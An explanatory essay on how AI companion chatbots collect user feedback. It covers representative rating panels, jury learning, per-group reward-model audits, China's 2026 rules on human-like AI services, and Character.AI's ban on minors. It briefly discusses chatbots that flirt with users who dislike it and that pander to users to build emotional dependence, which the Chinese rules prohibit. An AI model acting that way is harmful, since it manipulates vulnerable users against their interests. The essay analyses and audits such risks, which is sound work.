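A company can recruit people who left its product or never tried it, and pay them to compare replies. PRISM and Community Alignment show that researchers can do this across many countries. But a representative panel would include few companion users. If 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship, as Pew found in the United States, a panel of 1,000 would include about 40 of them, and percentages based on their answers could be off by 15 points. The company would need to recruit extra companion users, then give their answers less weight when estimating what the public wants.

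Panellists also judge romantic conversations they are not part of. A reply that seems cloying in a transcript may be welcome to a user who has talked with the companion for three months, so a panel is better suited to judging what a companion should never do than how affectionate it should be.

A representative panel also needs clear instructions. Coyne points out that a rater asked whether most people would find a reply offensive is reporting on other people, while one asked whether the system should be able to produce it is helping to set a rule. If the wording is vague, some panellists will answer the first question and some the second. Screening can also make a panel less representative. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to reject raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense when the aim is to extend the researchers'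 judgement, but it would exclude panellists who disagree with them.

Coyne discusses jury learning, in which a model learns to predict each rater's judgements separately. The developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportions. With enough ratings from each group, a companion company could compare the choices of a jury drawn from its current users with those of a jury that matched the public. Where the two juries agreed, the company would not need to decide whose preferences should count.

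An audit checks how well the finished system serves each group. Suppose a reward model predicts 76% of users' choices correctly. Its accuracy could be 80% for romance seekers, who make up four-fifths of the test set, and 60% for casual chatters. To measure the accuracy for casual chatters to within five points, the auditor would need about 370 independent choices from that group.

An audit should compare each group's outcomes in a randomised trial, as well as checking the reward model's accuracy. Even when the reward model correctly predicts that some users dislike flirting, the chatbot can still flirt with them if the majority's taste outweighs theirs. Chai and Meta ran randomised trials but published only averages. If they had asked a random sample of new users what they wanted and reported retention for each answer, readers could see whether a new version kept romance seekers while driving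 others away.

Audits need less personal data than reweighting, because a company can ask a few thousand volunteers about themselves instead of labelling every user. The volunteers may not be typical users, but the company can at least check whether they use the app about as much as everyone else.

### Rules that change who supplies feedback

China has gone further than most countries in regulating what companion companies may do with conversations. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and similar tools that do not offer this kind of interaction are excluded.

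Article 16 bars providers from training models on interaction data that counts as a user's sensitive personal information unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it, according to a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). An English summary by another law firm, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the article the same way. Users can also delete their chat histories.

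CADE's *China moves to tighten rules on using chat logs to train AI* reported that the draft rule would have required companies to get explicit consent before using conversational data to improve their models. The final rule does not require this for ordinary chat, though China's general privacy law still applies.

The measures do not define sensitive information. China's privacy law defines it as information whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity or safety, such as health records, along with all personal information about children under 14. This definition would probably cover many intimate conversations but not small talk.

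Asking for consent could create a new skew. If few people consent, the model will learn mostly from casual conversation, and romance seekers will lose influence. If attached users are the most willing to consent, they could gain influence. Suppose equal numbers of romance seekers and casual chatters have sensitive conversations, and 60% of the first group consent but only 30% of the second. Two-thirds of the consenting users would then be romance seekers. Asking for consent is still right, but a company that does so should check which users agreed.

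Other articles affect the pool more directly. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18, and requires a guardian's consent before children under 14 use other human-like services. If age checks work, only adults will supply feedback on romantic companions. Providers also may not pander to users in ways that induce emotional dependence, or make dependence a goal of the service. These rules limit what a company can reward, even if every user approves.

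Article 11 requires providers to make their training data more diverse, but not to make it representative of any population. Article 23 is more useful for checking skew. It requires providers to assess how many users they have, how old those users are and how long they spend on the service, and to report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do this before launch and again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The required assessment does not include gender or motive, and it covers users, not the people whose feedback trains the model.

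Unless another law sets the penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). That is small for a large company, so the power to suspend a service is a stronger threat.

Character.AI restricted its user base. On 29 October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company also said it would introduce new age checks.

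If Character.AI trains on users' reactions, the ban could remove a larger share of its feedback than of its users. Suppose 10% of users were minors and each gave three times as much feedback as an adult. Minors would have supplied 25% of the feedback, and new conversations would include none from them. The remaining feedback would represent adult users better if the adults who rate replies are typical of those who don't.

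The ban on teenagers does not remove what a model has already learned from them. If the company keeps training the same model on new feedback, the teenagers' influence may fade slowly or persist in situations that adults rarely raise. To remove it, the company would have to retrain from a version that predates their feedback and leave that feedback out, which requires knowing which feedback was theirs. Any teenagers who pass the age check will be harder to find than before, because the company's records will list them as adults.
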